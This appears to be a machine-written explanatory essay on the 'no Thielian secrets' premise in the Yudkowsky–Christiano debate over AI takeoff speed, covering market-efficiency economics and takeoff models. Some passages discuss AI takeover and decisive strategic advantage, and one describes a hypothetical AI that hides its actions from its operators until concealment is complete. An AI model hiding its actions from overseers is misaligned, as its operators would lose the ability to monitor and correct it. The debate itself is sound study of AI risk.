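# The "no Thielian secrets" premise in AI takeoff debates: could the path to AGI be common knowledge among investors?

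## What the premise says and where it comes from

The "no Thielian secrets" premise is that when companies or governments are seriously developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), nobody can win a large advantage by knowing something about building it that others have overlooked. AGI here means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. The premise assumes that the path to AGI is by then familiar and obviously profitable, and that many well-funded competitors are already pursuing it. The name comes from Peter Thiel, the investor and PayPal co-founder, who advises founders of companies to look for valuable truths that other people have missed, which he calls secrets. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) who expects AGI to end in human extinction, described the premise in September 2021. He attributed it to Paul Christiano,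 an AI safety researcher who expects much more gradual change, and did not hold it himself.

Their disagreement is about takeoff, the passage from AI that is roughly as useful as a human to AI that is far more capable. Takeoff is slow, or gradual, if AI has large effects on the world years before the far more capable AI arrives, and fast if it does not. In a slow takeoff, governments and companies get years of experience with powerful but limited systems. A fast takeoff leaves little time to react, and whoever builds AGI first may hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Secrets matter because a small group that alone knows how to build AGI could go from obscurity to dominance before anyone else has started.

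### Christiano's definition of slow takeoff

Yudkowsky had debated the question as early as 2008 with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected progress to be smoother and more widely shared. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, treats Christiano as Hanson's successor on the gradualist side. Christiano earned that position with his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018), in which he argued that AGI would come through a continuous and widely spread acceleration rather than a breakthrough within a small group. He made the claim checkable by predicting that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

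Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. The world economy grows at 3 or 4 per cent a year, doubling roughly every twenty years, so even a slow takeoff would be far outside economic experience. The definition specifies the order of events but not their dates.

Christiano's test can also miss gradual progress. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* splits the economy into AI-driven and other parts, and notes that AI could improve steadily while its share of output stays too small to notice until late. In an invented example, AI starts at 1 unit of output in 100 and quadruples every year, while everything else grows at 3 per cent. Total output at yearly intervals is 100, 106, 121, 172 and 367. It more than doubles in the final year, but grew by less than 80 per cent over the four years before that. This economy fails the test even though each part grew at a constant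 rate. Yudkowsky's complaint about the measure went further, because he expected growth to stay near 5 per cent a year until the day AI killed everyone, so that output figures would give no warning.

Christiano's basic case is that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the full version, so someone will build it first, and that a slightly worse AGI would transform the world almost as much. He brought up investment in several places, most plainly when he considered whether AGI might arrive as a by-product of other work and answered, "I expect people to see AGI coming and to invest heavily." He also considered whether AGI might depend on some "secret sauce", a single ingredient without which nothing works. He thought such ingredients had been uncommon in the history of technology and saw no reason to expect AGI to be an exception. The essay comes closest to stating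 the no-secrets premise in these two passages, though in both Christiano gave only his view of what was likely and did not rule secrets out.

### What Thiel means by a secret

Thiel set out his idea of secrets in a 2012 Stanford course on startups and in the book *Zero to One* (2014). He divides truths into three kinds, as Chicago Booth's *Peter Thiel on Entrepreneurship* reports: conventions, which everyone accepts; mysteries, which nobody can work out; and secrets, which are hard but possible to find out. In the eleventh class of the course, he gave superstring theory as an uncertain case. Its critics suspect that no experiment could ever settle it, which would make it a mystery and years of effort on it a waste. If it is only very hard, it is a secret.

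One boundary of the category therefore depends on nature and the other on people. A secret becomes a convention when enough people believe it, and *Lecture notes by Peter Thiel* says that conventions can also be covered up and become secrets again. The same class distinguishes secrets about nature from secrets that people keep. Both kinds could matter for AGI. For example, a certain training method might work if scaled up without anyone knowing it yet, or a rival laboratory might be keeping its results quiet.

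Thiel thinks most people have stopped believing in secrets, and he gives four causes: a habit of working in small steps, fear of being wrong, complacency among people who are already comfortable, and reluctance to think that some people see important things others miss. In the book, he describes the last as the idea that the world is "flat". Someone who pictures the world as one vast competitive market of talent will ask, before looking for anything new, whether somebody cleverer would have found it already. Yudkowsky thinks much the same question underlies the gradualist view of AI.

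Thiel says that in economics, people who don't believe in secrets put their faith in efficient markets. His counterexamples are the bubbles in internet shares in 1999 and American houses in 2005, when prices supposedly reflected everything that anyone could know. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) recounts how a student, Blake Masters, posted his class notes on Tumblr and then turned them into *Zero to One* with Thiel. Alexander equates a secret with a violation of the efficient market hypothesis. That definition is too narrow for the AI debate, because prices can reflect everything that people know and still not reflect a fact that nobody has discovered. When Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained the term to Christiano in 2021, he included both important truths that no one has found yet and those that a few people have found and most have not. A Thielian secret about AGI may be either, provided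 that it gives an edge to whoever acts on it.

### The exchange of September 2021

On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay in an online chat, and Christiano joined him that evening to argue. MIRI published the transcripts later that year. The two men spent much of the evening trying and failing to find a near-term prediction on which they differed, but one question came close to the later charge. Yudkowsky asked whether, on Christiano's view, the decisive system had to be a typical member of a class of technologies that was already earning trillions of dollars. If it could be at the edge of that class, somebody might invest a billion dollars in it before anybody else had invested a hundred million. Christiano accepted the prediction that it would be typical, for some suitably precise meaning of "a plain and obvious example" of the profitable technology. He guessed that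 the world was then spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and development and $100 billion on hardware research, and he expected the sums near AGI to be in the trillions. He said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if investment went from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year.

The next day Yudkowsky called the essay's assumptions "a perfectly anti-Thielian setup for AGI" in a further comment. On his reading, the assumptions rule out a situation in which a great deal of money flows into AI but not quite down the key path, so that someone could spend $1 billion on computing power for that path before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. They require that a wide range of powerful actors know how profitable the path is, can use that knowledge, and have been using it from the earliest possible moment.

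The sums in the test matter less than the words "key path", because a trillion dollars could go into AI research while the approach that leads to AGI stays underfunded. The answer therefore depends on how broadly the path is defined. If it is deep learning as a whole, many organisations had spent heavily on it before 2021, and no newcomer could have had it to themselves. If it is one recipe for training one kind of system, nearly every advance starts as one group's private path. The test separates the two views only when the path is defined between these extremes, as an approach that an informed investor could have identified beforehand and chosen to fund or ignore.

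Yudkowsky granted that a world without secrets is coherent. He had written fiction set in one, dath ilan, a planet of intelligent people whose economy really is in equilibrium. When a disease like Covid-19 appears there, mRNA vaccine factories already exist, because somebody calculated long before that fast vaccines would be very profitable in a pandemic and no law holds the price down. Prediction markets forecast the outbreak and the factories start up. He wrote that Earth does not work like this, and that much of its technological progress has come from areas where nobody had agreed in advance which designs would be profitable. The vaccine example is an awkward fit for a thesis about secrets, though, because it was hardly a secret in 2019 that a pandemic would come one day and that vaccines would then be very valuable. People knew this but lacked the incentives and the freedom to act on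 it.

He thought it quite possible that AGI lay further along a path investors had already taken, one whose first steps were secrets when now-famous tycoons took them but which dozens of competitors have since crowded. He could also imagine, "though a bit less so", that AGI lies straight ahead in the central direction of the gold rush, and he allowed that his sense of history might be skewed towards the interesting cases in which someone had to swerve. Even then he doubted that leads would vanish, because the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, like Intel before it, held an advantage that others did not share, even though chipmaking has a roadmap everyone can read and competitors who invest billions. He also thought that everybody would still die. He did not accept the crowded path as the default, and he thought anyone who claims to know that AI will come to resemble the semiconductor industry should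 be able to explain how they know it. If Christiano was right, the absence of secrets about AGI was itself something of a Thielian secret in 2021. He added that he believed in secrets of that sort, so Christiano might know such a thing even though he did not.

Christiano never adopted the label. On 23 September he said that he had not read Thiel and had only "a vibe" of what a Thielian secret was. He based his own position on two beliefs. The first, which he called a strong empirical fact about technology, was that doing something valuable generally takes a lot of work. The second, which he called a slightly less strong fact about sociology, was that bigger returns generally draw more people. Either belief is enough to make a sudden private triumph unlikely, because a small group won't get far on one clever idea if much work is needed, and it will have competitors if the expected returns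 are large. He thought that the more people have searched an area, the more confident one can be that doing much better there will take a great deal of work. He readily agreed that single tricks transform individual AI projects all the time, but denied that they do so at the state of the art, where people have already found the easy gains.

This is a weaker claim than the one Yudkowsky attacked. "Generally" allows exceptions, and "more people" does not mean that several actors invest in every profitable path as soon as it opens. On Christiano's view secrets can exist, mostly in small fields and about things of little immediate value, which is how he accounted for the Wright brothers. Yudkowsky replied that he too believed that valuable things often take much work, but that the conclusion also required AGI to cost something like $100 billion, several parties to invest $10 billion first, and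 that $10 billion to produce large benefits on its own. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, raised a difficulty for Yudkowsky's side. Thiel has been a phenomenal investor, but he has also backed many companies with grand plans for physical technology, and Karnofsky could not think of one that had come close to its vision. Someone who gives more than a 5 per cent chance to a sudden leap in AI, because it depends on unknown facts about the physical world, has to explain why the same reasoning does not apply to every startup with a good story.

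On 2 October Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, summarized the two worldviews. In Christiano's, humanity already has basically all the fundamental insights it needs for AGI, and what remains is painstaking scaling. In Yudkowsky's, large insights are still missing, and progress will be fast once someone finds them. This is the technical root of the disagreement, but whether insights are missing is a separate question from whether secrets exist. If all the insights were published but most of the industry disbelieved them, the path to AGI would still be a secret.

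### The five parts of the premise

Yudkowsky's description runs several claims together. They can fail separately, and different evidence bears on each.

1. *The path is known.* The actors who matter can tell which line of research leads to AGI. Success from an approach that the large developers had dismissed would count against this.
2. *Its payoff is known.* They also have roughly the right idea of what AGI, and each step towards it, is worth. A company can understand a method perfectly well and think of it as a curiosity.
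3. *Many actors can act on this.* Several of them have the money, the chips, the skilled staff and the legal freedom to follow the path.
4. *They act as soon as it pays.* Little time passes between the moment when a step becomes worth its cost and the moment when more than one actor takes it.
5. *So nobody holds a large unshared lead.* A lead is the time a follower needs to match what the front-runner can do today.

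The "so" in the statement about leads marks an inference, and neither it nor its converse always holds. TSMC's rivals know the path and its payoff, and they have money and spend it, but TSMC stays ahead because the skill of running such factories builds up slowly inside one organisation. A long lead therefore does not prove that anyone kept a secret. A laboratory might also find a true secret and lose it within months as employees leave or competitors work out from the product how it was made, so short leads are poor evidence that the path was known beforehand.

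Whether a lead is "large" also depends on how quickly AI goes from useful to overwhelming. A six-month lead is slight if that takes ten years, but if it takes three months, the leader would finish before a rival six months behind had started.

### Published, believed, common knowledge, priced in, acted upon

The claim that the path to AGI is "known" can mean at least five things. Suppose a laboratory discovers a training method that would lead to AGI if someone spent enough on it.

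The method is published once anyone can read about it, even if few people have and fewer think it works. It is widely believed when most competent people in the field accept that it leads where the laboratory says. It is common knowledge, in the strict sense used by philosophers and game theorists, when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. It is priced in when asset prices already reflect it, so that acting on the information earns no extra profit. It is acted upon when somebody puts money and people into it.

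None of these guarantees the others. A few well-funded traders can move a price while most researchers remain doubtful, so a fact can be priced in without being widely believed. A company can act for years on a result it has never published, and if its shares aren't traded, there may be no price to reflect that result. People can also believe something without acting on it. Before Covid-19, the value of fast vaccines in a pandemic was plain, but Earth had not built the factories that stand ready in dath ilan. People who discuss AI also use "priced in" loosely to mean that they saw something coming. When DeepMind presented Gato, a single system for many tasks, in 2022, some commentators said the advance was already priced in, but the median forecast for AGI on the prediction site Metaculus moved about a decade closer.

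The slow-takeoff argument mainly requires several well-funded actors to pay for each useful step soon after it becomes worthwhile, so that weaker systems are built and used before the strongest ones. Only the people who decide on this spending need to believe in it, perhaps the leaders of a dozen companies and their financiers, even if the rest of the field is dismissive. Publication helps methods spread faster, but rivals can also discover a method independently or hire someone who knows it. Accurate stock prices would direct capital to the right firms, and prices are useful evidence of what investors think, but a rich company can pay for research that the stock market ignores.

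The argument doesn't need strict common knowledge. Common knowledge matters when an action is worthwhile only if others take it too, as when people switch from one currency to another. A company that expects large profits from a better AI system has reason to build it whatever its rivals know, and would prefer that they knew less. A startup that will need more funding rounds comes closest to being an exception, because its first backers must expect later investors to be persuaded too. But that requires only one or two levels of belief about other people's beliefs.

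Even if everyone who knows a path to AGI acts on it promptly, investors cannot fund a path that nobody has discovered, and Yudkowsky's wording covered only paths known "to any human being at all". In late September 2021, Bensinger said he could understand how a detailed roadmap to AGI would justify Christiano's confidence, but not how the efficiency of the machine-learning field would, since an undiscovered fact can still surprise an efficient field. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, replied that a regularity can be good evidence before anyone knows its cause. He argued that if new facts in field after field have rarely had large immediate effects, one may expect the same of AI until some particular feature of AI suggests otherwise. Bensinger agreed that the argument was valid in form but doubted that it was that strong.

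## Economic theory: can competition leave no secrets?

Christiano argues in his essay that if someone can raise enough money to train an AGI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much, train an AGI that would merely transform the world, and enjoy six months of "absurd profits". Yudkowsky (2021) quoted this argument to attack it. Economists reason similarly about financial markets, where people competing for profits should soon use up any that are easy to get. In a world without Thielian secrets, competition would use up the easy profits from research directions as thoroughly as those from shares.

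For shares, the idea is known as the efficient-market hypothesis. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) quotes the economist Eugene Fama's statement that "at any time prices fully reflect all available information". If traders learn that a share selling at $10 is worth $12, they buy it until its price reaches $12. A price is efficient in this sense if nobody can use available information to predict whether it will, on average, rise or fall.

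### Markets nobody can beat, and societies that do what is worth doing

Yudkowsky thought that Christiano's picture required much more than efficient prices. His book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) distinguishes efficiency from inexploitability and adequacy, and he wrote that a reader of the book would recognise Christiano's essay as a description of an "adequate" world.

A market is inexploitable if nobody can profit from its mispricings, even if there are many. Yudkowsky's example is a town with 10,000 houses for sale, 20,000 buyers who think prices can only go up, and 10,000 fund managers who foresee a fall. The managers have no way to bet against a particular house, so the optimists set the price, and it stays too high. Startups are also hard to bet against. Color Labs raised $41 million for a photo-sharing service that many onlookers expected to fail. It did fail, and its team went to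 Apple for $7 million, but the onlookers had no way to profit from being right.

Adequacy means that a society does the things worth doing for a particular goal. In the book's simplified model of academic research, scientists take up any project that promises enough citations, and funders pay for any project that promises enough prestige. A cheap project that would save many lives but bring neither citations nor prestige stays undone, even though everyone is competing as hard as they can. A single altruistic scientist cannot fix this without an altruistic funder. So a society can leave very valuable things undone while offering no easy profit to anyone who notices.

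This framework supports Christiano more than Yudkowsky's remark suggests. The neglected projects in the book are mostly ones that pay nobody, whereas a useful step towards AGI would presumably make money, and many capable people are already trying to do that. In the housing example, too, overpriced houses stay mispriced, but investors would quickly buy a house that was obviously too cheap, and an overlooked path to AGI is more like the cheap house. However, a cheap house needs only one buyer, while the no-secrets premise requires several investors to pursue the same path at about the same time. Yudkowsky thought that technology very often advances where "investment wasn't dense enough to guarantee overlap".

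### Why prices cannot reveal everything

Grossman and Stiglitz asked who would pay for information if prices already revealed it. Their model has a safe asset with a fixed return and a risky one that pays θ + ε. A trader can learn θ by paying a cost c, but nobody can learn ε in advance. Traders who don't pay see only the price, but they know from long experience how prices relate to returns, so they can try to infer θ. They can't infer it perfectly because the supply of the risky asset also varies randomly. A high price may mean that informed traders have good news, or only that little of the asset is for sale.

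The information becomes less valuable as more traders buy it. Their trades move the price more, so everyone else can infer more from the price for free. Each informed trader also has fewer uninformed traders to trade against. The number of informed traders settles where the advantage of knowing θ just covers its cost.

Without noise, the market has no equilibrium as long as the information is cheap enough to be worth buying in the first place. Suppose some traders have paid to learn θ. Only their demand moves the price, so everyone else can infer θ exactly from it. Each informed trader could stop paying and do just as well, so they all stop. The price then contains no information, and anyone who pays for θ has an edge over the whole market, so somebody starts paying again.

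With noise there is an equilibrium, and the model gives an exact figure for how much stays hidden in it. Let n be the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε, so that a high n means the information on sale is good, and let a measure how strongly traders dislike risk. The share of the variation in θ that uninformed traders cannot infer from the price is then

(e²ᵃᶜ − 1) / n

If n is 1 and a times c is 0.05, about 10.5 per cent stays hidden. Doubling the cost raises this to about 22 per cent. The formula does not include the amount of noise. More noise makes the price harder to read, but it also makes the information more profitable, so more traders buy it, and the two effects cancel exactly.

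Grossman and Stiglitz proved these results for one convenient form of preferences and normally distributed returns, and offered the general versions as conjectures. They said they wanted to redefine market efficiency rather than destroy it. They ruled out a market in which information costs something and prices reveal all of it, but prices still reveal most of it where information is cheap or very precise.

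Similar reasoning applies to research. Suppose every laboratory could copy any rival's method immediately and for free. A company that spent $1 billion finding a new method would then face competitors with the same method and an extra billion dollars, so no company would fund the search to get ahead. In the share market, once everyone has stopped paying for information, somebody starts again, because a lone informed trader can profit before the information is reflected in the price. But a lone laboratory could not get ahead this way, because its rivals would copy its method immediately, so the situation in which nobody searches for an advantage is stable.

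In such a world nobody would hold a lead, as the last part of the no-secrets premise requires, but many facts about how to build AGI might well remain undiscovered. Perfect sharing would therefore undermine the premise's claim that the path is known, unless somebody paid for research for other reasons. Governments and universities do, and so might a chipmaker that sells to every laboratory and gains from a method they all use. But to the extent that AI research depends on companies hoping to beat each other, a company that discovers something must, for a time, have something the others lack.

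### Ideas are hard to sell and hard to keep

A small group that discovers something important about AGI would find it difficult to sell the discovery to the company that can use it best, so investors may not quickly learn of the path through such a sale. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) explains that buyers cannot tell what information is worth until they have it, and once they have it they no longer need to pay. Legal protection such as a patent helps only partly, because it is hard to define an idea sharply enough to distinguish it from similar ones.

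A buyer who can't inspect an idea may offer what similar ideas have been worth on average. That price is far too low for an exceptional idea, so the people with the best discoveries have the most reason not to sell. They can use the discoveries themselves, but as Arrow noted, others may be much better at it. For example, a research group might understand how to train a new kind of system but have no data centre.

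Arrow's analysis also gives reasons to expect that secrets won't last. Any productive use of information reveals at least part of it, and employees take what they know to their next employer. The difficulty of owning ideas therefore keeps a discovery with its finder until someone uses it, but then helps rivals catch up.

Arrow concluded that private companies will spend too little on research, and that the shortfall will be worst for basic research, whose results are useful mainly for doing more research. Part of the reason is that research is risky, and nobody can sensibly insure a company against failing to invent something, because the insurance would weaken its efforts to succeed. A large corporation with many small projects can insure itself, but only imperfectly. Arrow also thought it was important to try a wide variety of approaches early on, when there is little basis for choosing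 between them.

This shortfall is not by itself evidence of secrets. Arrow compared what companies spend with what would be best for society, whereas the no-secrets premise is only that companies fund whatever would be profitable for them. Every company may know about a line of basic research and not fund it because the results would benefit competitors just as much. A government or a billionaire with an unusual interest in AGI could still fund it for other reasons.

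A company's existing profits can make it slow to adopt a new method, even one it understands perfectly. Suppose the new method would earn $100 million a year and the company already earns $60 million from the old one. Switching would gain it only $40 million, while an outsider would gain the full $100 million. Arrow used a similar comparison to argue that monopolists have less incentive to invent than inventors who supply a competitive industry. But he assumed that no one could enter the monopolist's market. If an outsider can enter, the company also risks losing its existing $60 million, which gives it more reason to switch quickly.

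### Knowing better without having the money

Finance textbooks describe arbitrage, buying something in one market and selling it at a higher price in another, as free of risk and requiring no capital. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, argued that nearly all real arbitrage needs capital and involves risk. A few specialists do most of it, with money from investors who don't really understand the trades.

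Their example is a contract to deliver German government bonds, which trades at 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys in London, sells in Frankfurt and deposits 6,500 marks with the two exchanges as security. If the prices meet, he makes 5,000 marks. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, he has to pay the exchange another 5,000 marks, even though the opportunity is now twice as good. His backers, who see only the loss, may reasonably conclude that he is less able than they thought and withdraw their money, which forces him to close the trade at a loss while the gap is still wide. Shleifer and Vishny thought that something like this had happened with American bank shares in 1990 and 1991. Many funds that bought the shares as bargains lost most of their clients' money as prices kept falling, and did not survive long enough to profit from the recovery.

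The same problem makes specialists avoid slow, erratic bets, even good ones. Shares that are cheap relative to the company's assets have tended to do better than fashionable ones, but over a single year they beat the S&P 500 index only about 60 per cent of the time. A manager with a short record may not survive a bad year. Shleifer and Vishny accepted that such a pattern becomes less profitable as more investors understand it, but they thought investors act on it only long after it has become public.

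An unfashionable research direction is harder to back than underpriced shares. Its backers can't check the researchers' reasoning, so they will judge by results, and there may be none for five years. A published path can therefore remain unused. This matters less if somebody has both the understanding and the money. Shleifer and Vishny noted that enough traders with secure funds would undo the effect they described. In research, one such person can keep a direction alive, but the no-secrets premise rules out directions with only one patient backer.

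### What rivals can learn from a disagreement

In the cases so far, people with the same information may still come to different conclusions. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976) proves a limit on such disagreement. If two people start from the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either has learned anything, and their present probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Each can treat the other's opinion as evidence, so they cannot both go on knowing that they differ without one of them having a reason to change their estimate.

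Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, showed what this implies for markets. If traders dislike risk and have already made every exchange that would benefit both sides, they will not trade with each other when some of them later receive private information. Suppose an owner values an asset at $100 and someone offers her $110. She concludes that the buyer must know something she doesn't, so she refuses. She would also refuse to buy the same asset at $90, because she would conclude that the seller had bad news.

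Milgrom and Stokey also showed that an equilibrium with fully revealing prices always exists in their setting. This doesn't contradict Grossman and Stiglitz, because Milgrom and Stokey's traders receive their information for free and so have no cost to recover. In AI research, the information usually costs a great deal to obtain.

If these results described AI companies, secrets would be hard to keep. When one company spent $1 billion on an approach that the others thought worthless, they would conclude that it knew something and become more optimistic, which would close the gap in belief that made the approach a secret. Real competitors often conclude instead that the company is making a mistake. The results don't rule this out, because they depend on demanding assumptions. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) points out several that Aumann's proof needs but his statement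 of the theorem leaves out. For example, it must be common knowledge which prior the two people share, and that each updates on it in the standard way. *Learning and Belief Based Trade* argues that a common prior may be too strong an assumption for people who are still learning how the world works.

Yudkowsky and Christiano, for example, each knew what the other thought and still disagreed widely. At least one of the assumptions is therefore false for them, and there is little reason to expect it to hold for the heads of rival laboratories, who tell each other much less.

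The results also don't rule out startup funding. A founder has an idea and needs money, so selling part of the company to an investor can benefit both, even if they agree completely about the company's prospects. Milgrom and Stokey's theorem covers only trades motivated solely by differences in information.

### Ten rivals or one believer

A trader who thinks a share is overpriced can sell it short. He borrows the share, sells it, buys it back later and returns it, and he profits if the price has fallen. Short selling requires identical units, an owner willing to lend them and a market price. A research direction has none of these. A sceptic can refuse to fund it, or bet against a listed company that pursues it, but that company's share price will also depend on its many other projects. Optimists therefore decide how much money a direction gets, and an overrated one can stay overfunded for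 years.

By contrast, an investor who thinks a research direction is underrated can pay for the work himself, without selling anything short. If he were buying underpriced shares, his purchases would push up the price until the bargain disappeared, and the rising price would alert others. Paying for research may bid up the wages of a few specialists, but the direction itself has no price that would rise and alert others. Other investors' low opinion of the direction doesn't hurt him, since it only keeps competitors away.

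Suppose, for example, that a certain method of building AGI would bring a prize worth $1 trillion if it worked, and that each attempt costs $1 billion. The method works either for everyone or for no one, and if it works, each company that tried it has an equal chance of winning the prize. If the chance of success is 1 per cent, a single entrant expects to win $10 billion. With two entrants, each expects $5 billion, and with ten, each expects $1 billion, which just covers the cost. So if everyone believes the chance of success is 1 per cent, companies will keep entering until there are ten.

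Now suppose that everybody except one company puts the chance at 0.05 per cent. An outsider expects to win only $500 million for a cost of $1 billion and stays away. The believer enters alone, with an expected gain of $9 billion by its own estimate. Between these extremes, the number of rivals depends on what the outsiders think:

| Chance that outsiders give the method | Attempts, including the believer's | Believer's expected gain |
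|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1 | $9 billion |
| 0.2% | 2 | $4 billion |
| 0.5% | 5 | $1 billion |
| 1% | 10 | zero |

The believer doesn't need private facts. If it is right about the 1 per cent, its secret may be only that it interprets published experiments differently from the outsiders. Even then, the attempt fails 99 times in 100, and one failure would be almost no evidence about whose estimate was better. If the outsiders are right instead, the believer is losing $500 million on average. The fact that a company is alone in pursuing a direction therefore doesn't show whether it has found a secret or is just too optimistic.

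In the example, each company decides only once, whether to spend the whole billion. Christiano's argument depends on smaller steps along the way. Suppose the believer first spends $10 million on a small version, and it produces a striking result that is 20 times as likely if the method works as if it doesn't. Outsiders who gave the method a 0.05 per cent chance of working should now give it about 1 per cent. That is enough for nine of them to enter before anyone has finished the full attempt. If the small version also earns money, they have a further reason to enter. A believer who foresees this will want to keep the result quiet, but may be unable to raise the billion without showing it to investors, which is Arrow's problem again. If a method shows no promise until someone has spent the full billion, outsiders get no such early evidence.

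### How large and how lasting

Grossman and Stiglitz's result rules out a world in which discoveries cost money, companies make them only to get ahead, and nobody ever has an advantage. Christiano's argument allows for some secrets if they are small and brief, and theory is much less useful for judging whether they are. In the formula for share prices, almost none or almost all of the information can stay hidden, depending on what it costs, how good it is and how much traders dislike risk. Nobody has comparable figures for research on AGI. The result of the entry example likewise depends on whether outsiders put the chance at 0.05 or 1 per cent, which economics cannot determine.

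A company seeking profit will pay to search for a discovery only if it expects the discovery to stay exclusive long enough to repay its cost. If being ahead brings in an extra $100 million a month, a discovery that costs $1 billion must stay exclusive for ten months, and a trick that costs $10 million for about three days. These times are only minimums, and a $10 million trick may stay exclusive for years, by luck or because nobody else believes in it.

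## What the premise does in models of takeoff

Economic theory allows for secrets but can't predict how large they will be or how long they will last. Models of takeoff address how much difference a secret would make. This depends largely on whether AI improves smoothly or in jumps, which is a fact about the technology rather than about investors.

### Half the money, six months earlier

Christiano argues that someone would already have trained an AGI for half the money. Some steps of his argument rely on the no-secrets premise, and others rely on smooth returns, meaning that a slightly worse system has only slightly smaller effects.

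1. Somebody can now raise $X and train an AGI that could take over the world. This is the starting supposition.
2. Six months ago, $X/2 would have bought a somewhat weaker AGI. This assumes smooth returns, because half the money and older methods might instead have bought a system that didn't work.
3. The weaker AGI could have transformed the world. This assumes smooth returns again.
4. Its owner could have made enormous profits in six months. This assumes that the owner could control the system and that the law would let it be used.
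5. Somebody knew at the time how to build it and what it would be worth. These are the first two parts of the premise, that the path and its payoff are known.
6. Somebody who knew this could raise the money, and did so promptly. These are the third and fourth parts, that actors can act and that they act as soon as it pays.
7. So the weaker AGI came first, and the stronger one arrives in a world that AGI has already transformed.

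If X is $100 billion, the weaker system would have cost $50 billion. The world produces a little over $100 trillion of goods and services a year, so an owner who captured 1 per cent of that for six months would take in more than $500 billion, ten times the cost. The same argument applies to earlier systems. If the $50 billion system was worth building, a $25 billion system may have been worth building six months before it, and a $6.25 billion system a year before that. The argument stops at the first system that would not have paid for itself. Takeoff is gradual if the argument can be repeated many times, and fast if it stops after one or two steps.

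The "somebody" in steps 5 and 6 could be the same company each time. If that company built and sold every system in the chain, takeoff would be gradual without anyone else sharing in it. To rule out a large unshared lead, Christiano needs rivals, and he introduced them in a second argument, about war. If an AGI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, he argued, others could have spent less, earlier, on a large military advantage and used it to seize the owner's assets. Yudkowsky replied that this assumes both that everyone can easily control the most powerful AI they can build and that nobody in the future has the kind of technical lead DeepMind had in 2021.

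### Precursors that achieve little

Yudkowsky's main objection was to steps 2 and 3. He argued that a precursor with 95 per cent of a technology often has far less than 95 per cent of its effect. He asked where to find the earlier company that had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value, or the cryptocurrency that came a year before Bitcoin and carried a tenth as many transactions. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's technology but less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world.

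He also imagined an AI that wants to hide its actions from its operators. While it can hide only 95 per cent of what its actions mean, it does nothing because it expects to be caught. It acts once it is confident of hiding everything, so its behaviour changes suddenly even though its skill at concealment improves smoothly.

Christiano responded to the chimpanzee comparison in his original essay. He argued that evolution did not select for the ability to build power stations, and that qualities nobody is aiming for often change abruptly. AI developers will be aiming for usefulness, so it should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point, because the human case still shows that a small change in design can produce a very wide range of abilities at once.

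In a second debate a week later (Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky 2021), they argued about how small that change had been. Christiano guessed that humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in brain size, or in changes that go along with size. Extrapolating from the effect of brain size among people, he put a chimpanzee about four standard deviations below the human average, equivalent to an IQ of 40. Yudkowsky found the comparison plainly wrong. Elephants' brains weigh three or four times as much as humans', and he thought that if size were what mattered, elephants or large dinosaurs should have become intelligent first. Christiano answered that elephants need big brains to run big bodies and may have far fewer connections between neurons. Neither had figures that could settle the question, but if Christiano is right, the step from chimpanzee to human came mainly from scaling up the same kind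 of brain, and the example gives little reason to expect a missing ingredient in AI.

Christiano claimed that whatever the decisive system can do, earlier systems could do practically the same thing, only more slowly. In his view, if one AI can improve itself to superintelligence in a day, an AI from years earlier could have done it in a month, and would have reached superintelligence first. He denied that this view depended on how much of the technology the earlier systems contained.

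### A factor of 0.999 or 1.001

Yudkowsky's most precise objection concerns AI that improves AI. Christiano had written that before any AI is great at improving itself, some AI will be mediocre at it. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear reactor, where the multiplication factor is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. A chain reaction dies out at a factor of 0.999 and grows at 1.001. After 10,000 rounds, the number of fissions per round has grown about 22,000-fold at the higher factor and shrunk about 22,000-fold at the lower. The reactor at the lower factor is in one sense a near-perfect precursor, since the factors differ by only a fifth of a per cent, but it produces no explosion.

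Christiano replied that AI would take over from human researchers when it was about as fast as they were. He saw no reason for AI to contribute nothing when it needed a year to double its abilities, then overtake researchers only when it could double them in ten seconds. He expected AI's output to double every year while humans did the work, then in six months, then in three.

The reactor analogy supports Christiano more than Yudkowsky's use of it suggests, because a reactor below the critical threshold still multiplies the neutrons it receives from outside. Suppose each improvement that humans make to AI enables the AI to find k further improvements, each of which leads to k more. If k is below 1 and the chain has time to run its course, one human improvement yields a total of 1/(1 − k) improvements. That is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. If k rises slowly,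 AI research becomes ten times as productive before k reaches the threshold of 1, and everyone in the field notices. But if a single discovery takes k from 0.5 to 1.1, the only warning is that research had been going twice as fast as it would have without AI. Both cases involve the same threshold, so the disagreement is about the size of the steps towards it.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, described the difference in terms of how long a given AI, working alone, would need to improve itself to superintelligence. She, Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that an AI able to do it in two hours would come after one able to do it in two years. Christiano guessed that the time needed might halve every year. Going from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings, so the slower system would appear some 13 years before the faster one and reach superintelligence long before the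 faster one arrived. As Cotra understood Yudkowsky, the time is infinite for every system below some level of ability, then drops abruptly to a fairly small number. On that view, there may never be a slower system for investors to fund, even if they wanted to.

### Profits that regulators block

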